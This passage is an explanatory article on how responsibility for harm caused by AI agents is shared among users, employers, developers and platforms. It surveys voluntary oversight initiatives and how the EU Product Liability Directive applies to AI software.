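As a rule of thumb, economists who study law place the duty on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. If 10,000 customers of a cloud company each spend an hour checking their tokens, every round of checks takes 10,000 hours. The company's engineers might add a delay on deletions in a few weeks, and they would only have to do it once. The rule favours putting most design duties on developers and on the services that agents act upon. But customers who bear no loss have less reason to keep a backup, so some duties should overlap.

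Suppose an accountant's AI agent can pay suppliers and, with the accountant's approval, sends $1,900 to a fraudster posing as one of them. If the approval request showed that the bank details had changed the day before, and the accountant had only three requests to review that week, the accountant deserves a good part of the blame. If the request showed only a familiar name and an amount, the developer left out the change in bank details, which could have alerted the accountant to the fraud.

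If the accountant had 300 requests to answer that day, the employer created the conditions for the mistake, whatever the request displayed. The employer also chose to let the agent send money to new bank details without a phone call to the supplier. If the bank offers a hold on first payments to a new account and nobody had enabled it, someone should have been responsible for turning it on.

In each version the accountant clicked the same button, so an investigator who looked only at the approval record would reach the same verdict every time. The record should therefore also include what the accountant saw, how many requests came before this one, and who set the agent's limits.

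Users keep duties that nobody else can perform. They have to state what they want and what is off limits, say when they don't understand a request, and report mistakes, including their own. They are unlikely to report honestly if the employer treats every report as an admission of fault.

### What governments and experts are proposing

None of the four best-known recent initiatives creates a binding duty to supervise an agent, and they differ in whom they address.

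Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 as voluntary guidance for organisations that deploy agents. Under the framework, organisations should first limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, then choose checkpoints at which a person must give approval, such as before an irreversible action. Because reviewers are prone to automation bias, organisations should also train them and audit whether their oversight still works. Users should be told what an agent can do and should learn to use it responsibly. The checkpoints still rely on human approval, but they require far fewer approvals than a prompt for every command.

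More than 100 contributors from 13 countries worked on the 2026 Singapore Consensus, which followed a meeting in Singapore in May. It sets research priorities and describes itself as "not a policy document", so it isn't binding. A companion report by Bengio and colleagues sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents, drawing on developers' current practices. Human oversight is the tenth. The first is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. The PocketOS token is a clear example of what happens without it.

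The report also spreads responsibility over developers, deployers, cloud platforms and the open-source community. This list improves on the usual choice between user, employer and developer because it includes companies like Railway. It doesn't settle how these groups should share the costs when something goes wrong. Bengio and colleagues add that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that companies need stronger incentives to use them.

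UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed the Manchester Compact, an agreement between nations, on 30 November 2026. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Prime Minister's Office says that humans must always keep control of AI. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain plans to pursue it during its 2027 G20 presidency.

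So far this is a statement of aims. "Humans" could mean a worker, a company's board or a parliament, and what "control" requires depends heavily on which is meant. If governments agree on whom a developer must tell and how soon, the statement's part on disclosure could matter more to a body like Services Australia than the part on oversight.

Under the White House accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines implement voluntary commitments that the companies made in September.

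Under the accord, the human overseers work for the developer or audit it, which suits cases like the Medicare breach. The accord requires nothing of the companies that use agents. Until the standards appear, outsiders cannot tell what the overseers must check, whether they can stop a training run, or whether the auditors will publish their findings.

| Initiative | Whom it addresses | Legal force | How precisely it defines the human role |
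|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework for agents | Organisations that deploy agents | Voluntary guidance | In some detail: limits, approval checkpoints, training and audits |
| Singapore Consensus | Researchers, funders and policymakers | None | As one of ten principles, with examples of practice |
| Manchester Compact | National governments | Proposal only | Only in outline |
| White House accord | Six companies | Voluntary commitments | Names the teams and auditors; standards to follow |

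Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act will create enforceable duties, but only for systems on its high-risk list, which leaves out most coding agents.

### What the EU's new liability law changes

Oversight duties are meant to prevent harm, while liability law determines who pays for it. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the new Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853 into national law, and its rules apply to products that reach the market after that date. It replaces a directive from 1985, under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product. The new directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially.

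An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, given how they can be expected to use it. Claimants may therefore argue that an agent is unsafe if it depends on users reading hundreds of requests closely, though no court has yet had the chance to decide this.

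The directive also helps claimants who can't inspect the software. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose evidence. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, provided the claimant shows that this is likely. Developers remain liable for defects that arise from updates under their control, and for failing to supply updates needed for safety. Their defences include, in most countries, that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

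Suppose a defective agent directs a robot in a warehouse and the robot breaks a worker's arm. The supervisor could have pressed the stop button but was looking at another screen. The developer still owes the worker full compensation, because a third party's failure to act doesn't reduce the developer's liability to the victim. Under national law, the developer may then try to recover some of the money from the employer. If the supervisor is the one injured, however, a court can reduce the award because of the supervisor's own fault, so the directive protects overseers from the moral crumple zone less well than it protects other victims.

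Many failures of office agents fall outside the directive. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, or the loss of data that they don't use for professional purposes. A family whose agent deletes its photographs might have a claim. A European company in PocketOS's position could not claim, because it is not an individual and it used its database for professional purposes. A driver who lost a car booking could not claim for the wasted trip, since the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses.

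It would not cover the Medicare breach either, even if that had happened in Europe, because the agent injured nobody and OpenAI had not put it on the market.

For everything else, employers and users depend on national law. Someone seeking compensation from an employer for poor supervision will usually have to prove carelessness, and a worker's position depends largely on employment law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases but withdrew it in 2025. An employer can also become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies an agent outside the original developer's control. Between businesses, much depends on the contract, so a company should check how much its suppliers have agreed to pay for lost data before it gives an agent access to its database.
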